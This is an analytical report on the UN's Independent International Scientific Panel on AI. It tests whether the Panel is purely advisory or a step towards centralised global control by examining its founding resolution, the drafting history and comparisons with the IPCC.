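# The UN scientific panel on AI: IPCC-style advice or centralised global control?

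## The UN's AI panel and the two descriptions of it

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is a body of 40 experts who assess AI research for the 193 member states of the United Nations. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, appointed them on 12 February 2026. Within about a week, the Panel had been publicly described in two ways that are hard to reconcile. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, presented it as independent scientific advice and said that regulating AI was not the UN's role. Breitbart, a right-wing American news site, called it a drive for centralised global governance. The United States government had voted against the appointments and objected to the Panel as UN overreach.

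In the advisory framing, which is Guterres's, the Panel supplies evidence and governments decide what to do with it. In the control framing, the Panel is a means of placing AI under central UN direction. Each framing combines claims about legal powers and intentions with at least one about the future.

### The Panel, the Global Dialogue and the IPCC

The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of the governments, companies or universities they come from. Under the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they synthesise existing studies of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one summary report a year. They do no new research. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it can inform policy choices but does not recommend which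 to make. The Panel's remit excludes military AI. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. They launched a preliminary report with Guterres on 1 July 2026, at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. The meeting lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The General Assembly set its agenda, which covers safe and trustworthy systems, help for countries that lack computing power and skills, human rights, open-source models, and ways to make national approaches to AI compatible. The first full session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *From AI to 'killer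 robots'*, a page from UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses published climate research for governments. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created it in 1988. Its members are 195 states, whose representatives make the major decisions in plenary sessions, while hundreds of volunteer scientists write the reports. In its factsheet, the IPCC (2024) describes those reports as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, nearly the same phrase the General Assembly later used for the AI panel. The IPCC may set out what different responses to climate change would imply, but it does not tell policymakers which to adopt.

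### Where the Panel came from

The proposal for a scientific panel came from an earlier group, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Guterres formed it in October 2023, during the first rush of public attention to ChatGPT, and asked it how countries might govern AI together. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), contains seven recommendations, the first of which is an international scientific panel. The members named two precedents, the IPCC and the UN's scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation. They also recommended a regular policy dialogue, which they said would relate to the panel as the UN climate conference does to the IPCC. The remaining proposals were an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

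The advisory body did not recommend an agency with enforcement powers. Its members cited the practical difficulty of building international institutions on that scale, and added that their conclusion might change if AI's risks became more acute.

Later that month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared aims for digital technology annexed to a larger agreement, the Pact for the Future. *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (the International Telecommunication Union), reproduces their commitment to set up both the Panel and the Global Dialogue "within the United Nations". Diplomats from Spain and Costa Rica then spent months negotiating the details. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a disagreement over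 who should shape the Panel. Many Western states wanted an expert-driven process that chose people on merit, while many governments of the Global South stressed the right of states to a say in it. The General Assembly adopted a compromise text by consensus on 26 August 2025.

Guterres told the Panel's first meeting that its work was scientific, whereas the work of the advisory body that proposed the Panel had been "policy-oriented" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

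### February 2026

The Secretary-General's open call for candidates in October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications. The steps that followed in February took less than three weeks, and the last days coincided with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology held the summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers, from 16 to 20 February, according to UN India's announcement (2026).

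- 4 February: Guterres sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names and presented it to reporters in New York, in the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The list had 19 women and 21 men, with expertise running from machine learning and cybersecurity to public health and childhood development.
- 12 February: the Assembly appointed all 40, by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against; Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The meeting summary is the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.
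- 18 February: the Press Trust of India (PTI), a news agency, published an interview with Guterres ahead of his trip to the summit. It ran under the headline *Not UN's role to regulate AI, says Guterres* (2026) on ThePrint, an Indian news site.
- 19 February: Guterres spoke at the opening ceremony in New Delhi and announced the Panel's appointment there. The text is in the *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*.
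- 20 February: Guterres spoke again, at a session on the role of science in AI governance, which UN News covered in *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported his words that day together with those of Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser who led the American delegation. Breitbart published its article on the same date.

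PTI and AFP sell news stories that other outlets reprint or rewrite, so a phrase from either agency can appear in many places under other outlets' names. For example, the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026) from AFP.

The United States stated its objection five months before the Panel had any members. In September 2025, the day before the UN held a launch event for the Global Dialogue, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to CSIS.

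### Regulation and governance

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between regulation and governance, which people often treat as the same thing. Regulation means binding rules with some means of enforcement. Governance is broader and includes all the ways people steer a technology, from binding law to shared standards, norms and discussion. The Global Center on AI Governance's *What is AI Governance?* makes much the same distinction. It uses governance as the "umbrella term", covering strategies, white papers, impact assessments and a company's own ethical principles, and regulation for the part that follows from binding law.

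The European Union's AI Act is binding regulation, and companies that break it can be fined. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, have issued AI principles that no court enforces. K4D's *Shaping the Future of AI*, from a research programme at Britain's Institute of Development Studies, finds a trade-off between the two approaches. Binding rules take longer to negotiate and adapt, while non-binding arrangements are more likely to involve companies and civil society.

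On these definitions, governance includes regulation and a good deal else. A yearly meeting where ministers compare their AI policies counts as governance, and so, arguably, does a scientific report that officials use when they write the policies. Guterres can therefore disclaim regulation and still promote "science-led governance", as he did in New Delhi, without contradicting himself. But his disclaimer does not answer the American objection. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that the United States totally rejects "global governance of AI", which is the wider category. Taken at his word, he would object even to a UN forum that wrote no rules. The reason he gave, though, was the danger of "bureaucracies and centralized control", which sounds more like a fear of regulation. He clearly knows the distinction, because earlier in the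 same speech he called for both "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks" to earn the American public's trust in AI.

UN staff have not always distinguished between the terms either. In *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres*, Conor Lennon, a writer for the UN's news service, introduced a quotation from Guterres by saying that the Secretary-General was underscoring the urgency of regulating AI. The phrase in the quotation is "effective guardrails", which could mean law or something much softer. UNRIC put the heading "The AI regulation timeline" over a list that includes a speech and an advisory group's appeal. It can also be unclear who would do the regulating. An early AFP version of the New Delhi story, on the site SpaceDaily, described the Panel as aiming to help governments regulate AI. This means that national governments would make the rules and the UN would supply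 the evidence, but a reader going quickly might think the UN had set up a regulator.

### The claims inside each description

The advisory framing comes to three claims:

- A1: The Panel only advises.
- A2: The Panel follows the model of the IPCC.
- A3: The UN does not seek to regulate AI.

A1 concerns legal powers, and it is false if any state or company has to act on what the Panel writes. If anything, "advises" overstates the Panel's role, since an adviser normally recommends something and a non-prescriptive report does not. In the PTI interview, Guterres called the Panel a "fantastic source" of information for governments and the public.

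The comparison with the IPCC (A2) has a different origin. Guterres did not mention the IPCC in ThePrint's version of that interview. The comparison goes back to the advisory body's 2024 report, and AFP made it in February without attributing it to anyone. It can mean that the Panel does the same kind of work as the IPCC or that it has the same kind of structure. These claims need separate checking, because a group of individual experts could do the IPCC's work without being an organisation of governments.

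A3 is a claim about an institution's aims and covers more than the Panel. PTI linked it to the Global Dialogue in a paraphrase. Testing it requires looking at what UN officials ask for elsewhere as well as what the Panel may do.

The control framing comes to four claims:

- C1: The Panel can direct states or companies.
- C2: The Panel puts AI under the UN's sole direction.
- C3: The Panel is a step towards binding global rules.
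- C4: Governments hostile to open societies could steer the Panel.

C1 is simply the denial of A1, and the text of the founding resolution should largely settle which is right. C2 is a stronger claim, because sole direction requires both power and a monopoly of it. National regulators, the EU and groups such as the OECD would all have to give up their authority. The phrase closest to C2 in the official American statements is "centralized control". If C1 is false, a modified version of C2 could still be true, with some other UN body doing the directing and the Panel serving it.

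C3 is a forecast, so it is harder to test, but people who hold it can point to two UN texts. In the founding resolution, the General Assembly instructed the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, to hold talks among governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. In 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that AI might come to need institutions with "more authority" than the ones it was recommending, and listed monitoring, verification and enforcement among their possible functions. Although common understandings are not law and the advisory body was describing a possible need rather than a plan, the forecast has some basis in these documents.

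C4 is about the influence of non-democratic states. According to CSIS, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned of the Chinese Communist Party's growing influence over international AI bodies. CSIS analysts also thought that the emphasis on state sovereignty in the negotiations raised questions about how non-democratic states might influence the process. Ukraine shared the worry about influence, and although it supported the Panel, it abstained in February over the expert Russia had nominated.

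Only some of these claims exclude each other. A1 is incompatible with C1 but compatible with C3, as the IPCC shows. It has no power to tell a government what to do, yet its assessments, as the IPCC itself puts it, "underlie negotiations" under the UN's climate treaty. A panel on AI could likewise have no authority and still provide a basis for rules that governments later agreed among themselves. A3 and C3 are also compatible, provided that states, not UN officials, want the treaty. C4 does not depend on the Panel having any power. A government that managed to slant a purely advisory report would still benefit, because other governments would read it as neutral science.

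## What the founding resolution allows the panel to do

The first three of Resolution 79/325's twelve numbered paragraphs set up the Panel, the next five set up the Global Dialogue, and the last four cover both. A good first test of whether the Panel advises (A1) or directs (C1) is whom the UN General Assembly addressed and with which verbs. "Requires" appears only in paragraph 2, where it applies to candidates for the Panel. The Assembly "requests" action from the Secretary-General and "invites" its own President to appoint the Global Dialogue's co-chairs. It directly asks something of states and private companies only in paragraph 11, where it "encourages" them to support the work with voluntary contributions.

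### The Panel's task and its members

Besides the annual summary of existing research, the Panel may issue thematic briefs on subjects of its choice, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Up to twice a year, its co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear governments' views. The resolution contains no step at which governments approve or amend a report, and according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden wrote in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it was unclear whether states could filter what the Panel publishes. The resolution gives states no right to do so, although it does not prevent the Panel from inviting their comments on a draft.

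No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. The posts are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025). The panel has 40 members, so no single country or company can have much of a bloc. But employees of several companies in the same industry can still serve together. Tony Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN.

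The resolution's conflict-of-interest rule requires candidates to declare financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after appointment. However, the resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it has no procedure for excluding a conflicted member from a discussion or removing one who hides an interest. By contrast, each expert on the EU's scientific panel on AI must draw up a publicly available declaration, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the UN Panel's preliminary report or the documents on its organisation, but added that this was not evidence of capture. The gap is a reason to question how independent the Panel's advice is, but it does not give the Panel authority over anyone.

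The resolution's preamble excludes military AI from the work of both the Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Assembly did not explain how to apply this exclusion to general-purpose models, which both armies and civilians can use.

### A test of powers

Regulators usually have at least some of the six powers below.

| Power | What the resolution contains | Does the Panel have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Make rules | A "non-prescriptive" report (paragraph 1(a)) | No |
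| Inspect | Nothing on access to laboratories, models or data centres | No |
| Demand data | Use of existing research; informal consultation of experts (1(a), 1(c)) | No |
| License | Nothing on approving systems or developers | No |
| Penalise | Nothing on fines, sanctions or complaints | No |
| Spend | Secretariat support "within existing resources"; voluntary gifts (10, 11) | No budget of its own |

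The resolution does not mention inspection, licensing or penalties. This is good evidence that the panel has no such powers, because a power to enter a company's premises or to fine it would need someone to exercise it and a procedure to follow, and the resolution provides neither.

The Panel cannot demand data, which limits the quality of its advice. AI companies can decline to share unpublished information about their models. Tucker and colleagues complained that the preliminary report's claims about AI capabilities relied heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, even though its authors had warned about developers assessing their own systems.

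The Secretary-General must provide the Panel's staff support from existing UN resources. Governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which must be made public "in the interest of full transparency". Tucker and colleagues report that the Panel has named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the amounts or conditions, which seems to fall well short of full transparency.

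Based on the resolution's text, A1 is right and C1 is wrong. C2, the claim that the Panel puts AI under the UN's sole direction, is also wrong because the Panel cannot direct anyone.

### Why the resolution does not bind states

The General Assembly could not easily have given the Panel such powers even if most governments had wanted to. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and "make recommendations" about it. Articles 13 and 14 also refer to recommendations. Article 22 lets the Assembly create subsidiary bodies to help with its work, but it could hardly give them an authority over states that it does not have itself.

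In Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, member states agree to "accept and carry out" the Security Council's decisions. The Charter contains no equivalent general commitment to carry out General Assembly resolutions. Article 2(7) also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for enforcement measures by the Council.

The arrangement comes closest to compelling governments through the UN budget. Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, which predates the Panel by 80 years, the General Assembly approves the budget and decides each member's share of the expenses, which the member then owes. If "existing resources" includes staff on the regular budget, as it presumably does, a government that opposes the Panel still pays a little towards it.

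Assembly resolutions can still affect the law in slower ways. In the Institut de Droit International's *The Elaboration of General Multilateral Conventions And of Non-contractual Instruments* (1987), a commission of international lawyers concluded that the Assembly has no power to enact rules binding states in their relations with each other. But a resolution can lay the basis for a treaty by listing what the treaty should cover. It can also contribute to customary law, which develops from what states do when they believe the law requires it. In the commission's view, consensus adds to a resolution's authority, while a large or "qualitatively significant" opposition weakens its legal effect.

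Resolution 79/325 offers little on either route, because it contains no rule about how states should treat AI. A later resolution might contain one, and the Assembly's votes on nuclear weapons are a precedent for how far that could go. Year after year, large majorities asked for a treaty banning the use of these weapons. The International Court of Justice considered those votes in an advisory opinion, summarised in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The judges took them as a sign of what a very large part of the world wanted, but did not find a customary ban, partly because adherence to nuclear deterrence was still strong. A rule on advanced AI that the United States rejected would probably meet the same obstacle, because so many leading developers are American.

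### The best textual case for the control framing

Three passages give the control framing some support, mainly for C3, the forecast that the Panel is a step towards binding global rules.

In paragraph 4(d), the Assembly put the "interoperability and compatibility" of AI governance approaches on the Global Dialogue's agenda. Compatibility can be modest, as when two countries agree to recognise each other's safety tests. It can also mean pressure to converge, so a government that wants light rules has some reason to be wary of a forum where most others want heavier ones. Still, "approaches" is plural, and making different national systems work together assumes that they will continue to differ, which counts against C2.

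Paragraph 8, on the 2027 talks about "common understandings", is the strongest of the three. The result of those talks feeds into a review of the Global Digital Compact and into "further discussions", a phrase with no obvious limit. The lawyers who wrote in 1987 that a resolution can set the agenda for a treaty had this sort of document in mind. But the Assembly did not mention a treaty, and a treaty would bind only the states that consented to it.

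The Panel appears by name only in paragraph 9, where the Assembly encourages UN agencies, within their existing mandates, to take the contributions of the Panel and the Global Dialogue "into consideration" in their capacity-building work, meaning help with skills, computing and institutions. This could matter most in poorer countries, where ministries that get UN help with an AI strategy may well be given the Panel's reports as background reading. That would give the Panel real influence, although the ministries could ignore its reports.

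The two passages that deal most with governance concern the Global Dialogue, and the Panel is connected to them indirectly. After the Panel presents its report, the Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary of the meeting. Those who hold the 2027 consultations must take the earlier summaries into account. A finding from the Panel could end up in the common understandings, but the co-chairs or the governments could drop it at any stage.

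The UN's account leaves C3 open. In its FAQ, the UN answers the question of whether the Panel's work will lead to binding international regulation by saying that the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". This addresses C1, but not what governments might later do with the Panel's work.

### What negotiators added and removed

The drafts show how much governments were willing to let the panel do. Spain and Costa Rica issued an outline, a first draft and four revisions between February and July 2025, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). A fifth revision, dated 1 August, came with the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025). The provision that became paragraph 8 changed in almost every version.

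| Text | Date in 2025 | What was to come out of the talks on AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 28 February | "Non-binding outputs" |
| First draft | 19 March | A co-chairs' summary of each meeting |
| First revision | 15 May | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision | 4 June | A chapter in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Third revision | 24 June | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
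| Fourth revision | 17 July | A declaration negotiated by governments |
| Final text | 26 August | "Common understandings" reached in consultations |

*UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, describes the idea of a separate resolution as contentious and the last change as the most significant from the fourth revision. Someone clearly wanted a more formal product than the Assembly adopted. That supports C3 a little as a claim about what some governments would like, but counts against it as a claim about what they could get. Even the June proposal was for an Assembly resolution, which would not have bound states.

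The 15 May draft had the most institutional design. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes its "Plenary on AI", a permanent subsidiary body of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year and given the Panel input on its work. The Plenary would also have elected half of the 20-person committee that chose the Panel's members. Negotiators had deleted it by 4 June, leaving only the updates to the General Assembly. Oweke recalls that richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence, including the link for administrative and governance guidance that developing countries had proposed.

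The Panel's task also shrank. The United Nations' outline, *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), included watching for new developments, giving early warnings and starting "targeted research" on gaps in countries' capacity. In comments on the first draft, the International Chamber of Commerce, or ICC (2025), which represents businesses, sought a narrower task and asked for a clear statement that the Panel would conduct no new research. The final wording, "synthesizing and analysing existing research", is close to that, although other participants may have wanted the same thing. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the word "non-prescriptive" was added on 4 June.

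Several of the safeguards came late. The March draft of the UN General Assembly resolution required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the 4 June draft only encouraged them to. A revision three weeks later made disclosure a requirement again. It also introduced the ban on UN employees and a limit of two members per nationality, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The July draft replaced the nationality limit with a limit per affiliation, and the final text has both.

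Changes to paragraph 9 also bear on whether the Panel could exercise control. In the 24 June draft, the UN General Assembly would have decided that the work of the Panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute" to capacity-building with UN agencies. In the 17 July draft, the Assembly would instead have stressed that the work "will contribute" and encouraged the agencies to consider it. The later wording looks weaker, since "stresses" replaced "decides" and the agencies are free to consider the Panel's work and set it aside. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), however, presents the change as stronger language.

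In June 2025, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* warned that the two bodies might not deliver the transparent, effective and human rights-based approach they had promised. Others outside government feared instead that the UN would gain too much power.

### The review in 2027

Under paragraph 12, the General Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the terms of reference of the Panel and the Global Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. That review is set for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, about halfway through the Panel members' terms. Until June 2025, the drafts had a firmer but vaguer provision that the two bodies "shall be reviewed".

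The final resolution does not end the Panel if the Assembly takes no decision, but it also does not provide for a second group of members. The March draft made terms "renewable once" and had a staggered first cohort, but the final version dropped both features. Without a further decision, the Panel could still formally exist in 2029 with no members.

Governments could also use the review to widen the mandate, for example by allowing the Panel to recommend policies or by giving it a regular budget. Either change would make A1 less accurate. Under the Charter, they could not make the Panel a regulator of states through an Assembly resolution. That would take a treaty or some other form of consent.

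### What the mandate leaves open

Oweke calls the resolution vague and attributes this to political expediency, since governments could not agree on fuller principles. The resolution has no rules of procedure, so the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out how members choose topics, weigh evidence and settle disagreements. It also doesn't assign anyone to decide whether a sentence in a report is prescriptive.

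Practice already differs from the negotiated text in small ways. Negotiators removed early warning from the mandate, but UN staff describe the Panel in the FAQ as an "early-warning system". Negotiators also removed the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies from the provision on staff support. According to Oweke, states did not want to put that office in charge of the secretariat. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. In the FAQ, UN staff describe the secretariat's role as "enabling" and say that it does not direct the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues still want a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work because the office has its own policy aims.

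None of this gives the Panel powers beyond those in the resolution, but it does make the resolution a poor guide to how the Panel will use its influence. Even if governments make every decision, a report can influence them through the risks its authors put first and the evidence they choose to trust.

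## How far the panel resembles the IPCC

The claim that the Panel follows the IPCC model (A2) is mostly right about its work but mostly wrong about its structure. Both bodies assess existing research and leave policy choices to governments. However, governments run the IPCC. They decide what a report covers and agree on the wording of its summary, but they have no formal part in what the Panel's members write.

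### How the IPCC produces a report

Three working groups each write one volume of a full IPCC assessment. They cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of limiting it. Each group has a bureau, a small set of elected officers. In its procedures, the IPCC (2013) lays down these steps:

1. A scoping meeting of experts drafts an outline. Governments then decide in plenary whether to have the report at all, and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget.
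2. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau nominate authors. The bureau chooses among them and can add other experts, aiming for a mix of views, regions, experience and gender.
3. The lead authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research. Outside experts review it, normally for eight weeks.
4. Governments and experts review a second draft for at least eight weeks. Each government sends a single set of comments. Review editors, normally two to four per chapter, oversee the process, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
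5. Governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary for policymakers. They then meet to approve it line by line, in consultation with the scientists who wrote it.
6. Governments accept the full report behind the summary as a whole, without negotiating its text. The chapters remain the authors' responsibility.

Governments use the outline to influence what the authors will write about. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, describes attempts to keep terms such as "fossil fuel" out of the outline, because oil-producing countries wanted attention elsewhere. Once the outline is settled, the authors draft on their own, and governments then argue again over the summary. At the session on the latest IPCC synthesis report, Finland tried to add that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according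 to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

Governments can change the summary only in ways that are consistent with the chapters. This rule protects better against false statements than against omissions. For example, the Saudi delegation did not need to dispute the science to keep a sentence out.

### The two bodies compared

The Panel is much smaller than the IPCC. Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors for the IPCC's 2013 volume on climate science. The Panel has 40 members to cover every aspect of AI, from chip supply to child safety.

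| | IPCC | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the members? | 195 governments | 40 individuals, serving in a personal capacity |
| Who chooses the authors? | The working groups' bureaux, largely from nominations by governments and observer organisations | The Secretary-General proposes the members, who write the report, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves the text? | Governments: the summary line by line, the chapters as a whole | The members; the resolution gives governments no approval step |
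| How often do reports appear? | A full assessment every six to seven years, with special reports in between | One report a year, plus thematic briefs |
| How many people write them? | Hundreds for each volume | 40, with informal help from outside experts |
| Which negotiations do they feed? | The UN climate talks | The Global Dialogue, and through it the 2027 talks on "common understandings" |

Governments do control appointments to the Panel more directly than they control the choice of IPCC authors. The General Assembly voted on all 40 Panel members, whereas no government votes on the lead authors for an IPCC chapter. Before the Assembly's vote, ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Political influence over the Panel is therefore strongest before its members start work, while influence over the IPCC continues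 until its summary is finished.

### What approval by governments changes

In its factsheet on approval, the IPCC (2024) describes government endorsement as "underpinning the report's authority". A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary can't easily dismiss it at the next round of climate talks. *Politics of Approval*, another scholarly chapter, traces how approved sentences and figures pass into ministers' speeches and other organisations' reports, and from there into negotiations.

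The Panel has much less of this. Its members had "full discretion" over the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which states that its contents do not represent the views of the UN or any government. A minister who dislikes a finding can therefore dismiss it as the opinion of the Panel's 40 members.

The same arrangement makes the Panel more independent of governments. Tucker and colleagues consider line-by-line approval the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem", and going by the text of the resolution, the Panel does not share it. But the IPCC has stronger rules on independence from industry. IPCC authors disclose their interests confidentially, and a standing committee reviews the disclosures. The Panel's resolution provides for no such committee.

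Approval by governments also takes time, and since the IPCC works by consensus, a few governments can hold up the rest. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when the next three volumes should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many want all three before the end of 2028, when the "global stocktake", a formal review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, is due to finish. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the loudest in asking for a later date for the volumes on impacts and on limiting climate change. According to Basu's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026), they and their allies argue that more time would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part.

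On 4 December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable again. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, warned that countries might have to plan the next phase of climate action without consensus on questions such as how far some warming can be reversed. A dispute this long would make a yearly report on AI almost impossible.

The charge of unaccountability is stronger against the Panel than it would be against the IPCC, because no government can strike out a sentence in the Panel's reports that its voters would reject. The co-chairs' twice-yearly sessions with governments and the 2027 review provide control over the institution, but not over any particular finding.

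However, giving governments a say over the text would make it more plausible that those hostile to open societies could steer the Panel (worry C4). Under the IPCC's consensus rule, China and Russia could each block a sentence in the summary. Someone who objects both that governments don't control the Panel and that the wrong governments might control it has to decide which problem is worse.

### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

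Most people who proposed a body like the IPCC for AI wanted to change the IPCC's model. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended that the panel's members be individual experts instead of governments. It also recommended that the panel publish more often than the IPCC, with an annual report, quarterly research digests, and ad hoc reports when new risks emerged.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), three researchers associated with Oxford University, wanted to keep governments involved without giving each a veto. Their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government, and above it a council of 40 states elected by the General Assembly. The council would approve the annual report by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but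 changing the experts' wording would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 states. The researchers acknowledged that this voting system departed from the IPCC's consensus rule, and justified it by the need for speed and the breadth of the subject.

This seems a reasonable compromise. A finding that 27 governments had approved would carry more political weight than one from 40 individuals, and Saudi Arabia's objection to a line about fossil fuels would have ended up in a footnote. But the governments could also rewrite a finding that the experts thought correct. The General Assembly did not adopt the idea.

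Speed was the most obvious reason for departing from the IPCC. The Panel's preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would double at least ten times during one six-year IPCC cycle. But the IPCC is slow partly because of its checks. Its two main rounds of review take at least 14 weeks in total, before governments comment on the final summary. The Panel released its preliminary report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Oweke points out that long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, and that the Panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

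A second difficulty is company secrecy. Climate scientists mostly work from published research, and when IPCC authors cite something unpublished, reviewers can ask to see it. Much of the important evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it. If a company shared test results with the Panel in confidence, the Panel could not use them and still meet the IPCC's standard of openness. Morse and colleagues suggested an industry advisory council that would meet the experts at least three times a year, because companies have "unparalleled information" on capabilities and risks. That would probably bring in more evidence, but the companies would still choose what to disclose.

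AI researchers also disagree about what the published evidence means. Under IPCC rules, authors must identify opposing views that have significant support, and should express uncertainty in standard terms based on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement. Morse and colleagues wanted their expert committee to include "all credible positions" in its report. The General Assembly put no such rule in the Panel's resolution. Tucker and colleagues complain that the preliminary report smooths over disagreement, and they ask for standard terms like the IPCC's. The Panel would do well to follow the IPCC more closely here.

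### Two closer relatives

The advisory body's other precedent was the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation. The General Assembly created it in 1955, when fallout from nuclear weapons tests was alarming the public. About 30 member states send scientists to represent them. The committee assesses research on radiation exposure and its effects but sets no safety limits. Other organisations, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its findings when they write standards, and national regulators turn those standards into law.

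In some ways the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is a better comparison than the IPCC. The General Assembly created it, as it did the Panel, and it has always been small. Unlike the Panel, it has states as members. Its history gives some support to both framings, because it has never regulated anyone but its science has contributed to binding rules on how much radiation a worker may receive.

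The Panel's working method may be closest to that of the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, while more than 100 experts had "full discretion" over the content. The UN Panel's members used the same phrase about their own report. The resemblance is not surprising, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the Panel.

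### Influence without authority: the 1.5 °C report

The IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C of warming is the best-known example of what an assessment can do without legal power. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments set the aim of holding warming well below 2 °C and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. Small island states had pressed for the lower figure, but there was little research on what it would take, so the conference that adopted the agreement invited the IPCC to write a report on it. The IPCC accepted in 2016 and published the report in 2018. Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC made easy* (2023) places that year in the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle.

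The IPCC report *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* found that keeping warming to that level, with little or no overshoot, would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. It did not tell any country to adopt the goal or say how countries should share the cuts.

A week after the report came out, British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether the national target should change. The advisers recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law in June 2019, replacing an earlier target of an 80% cut. Later that year, New Zealand set in law a 2050 net-zero target for all greenhouse gases except methane from living things. "Net zero by 2050" soon became a common target in national pledges and company plans.

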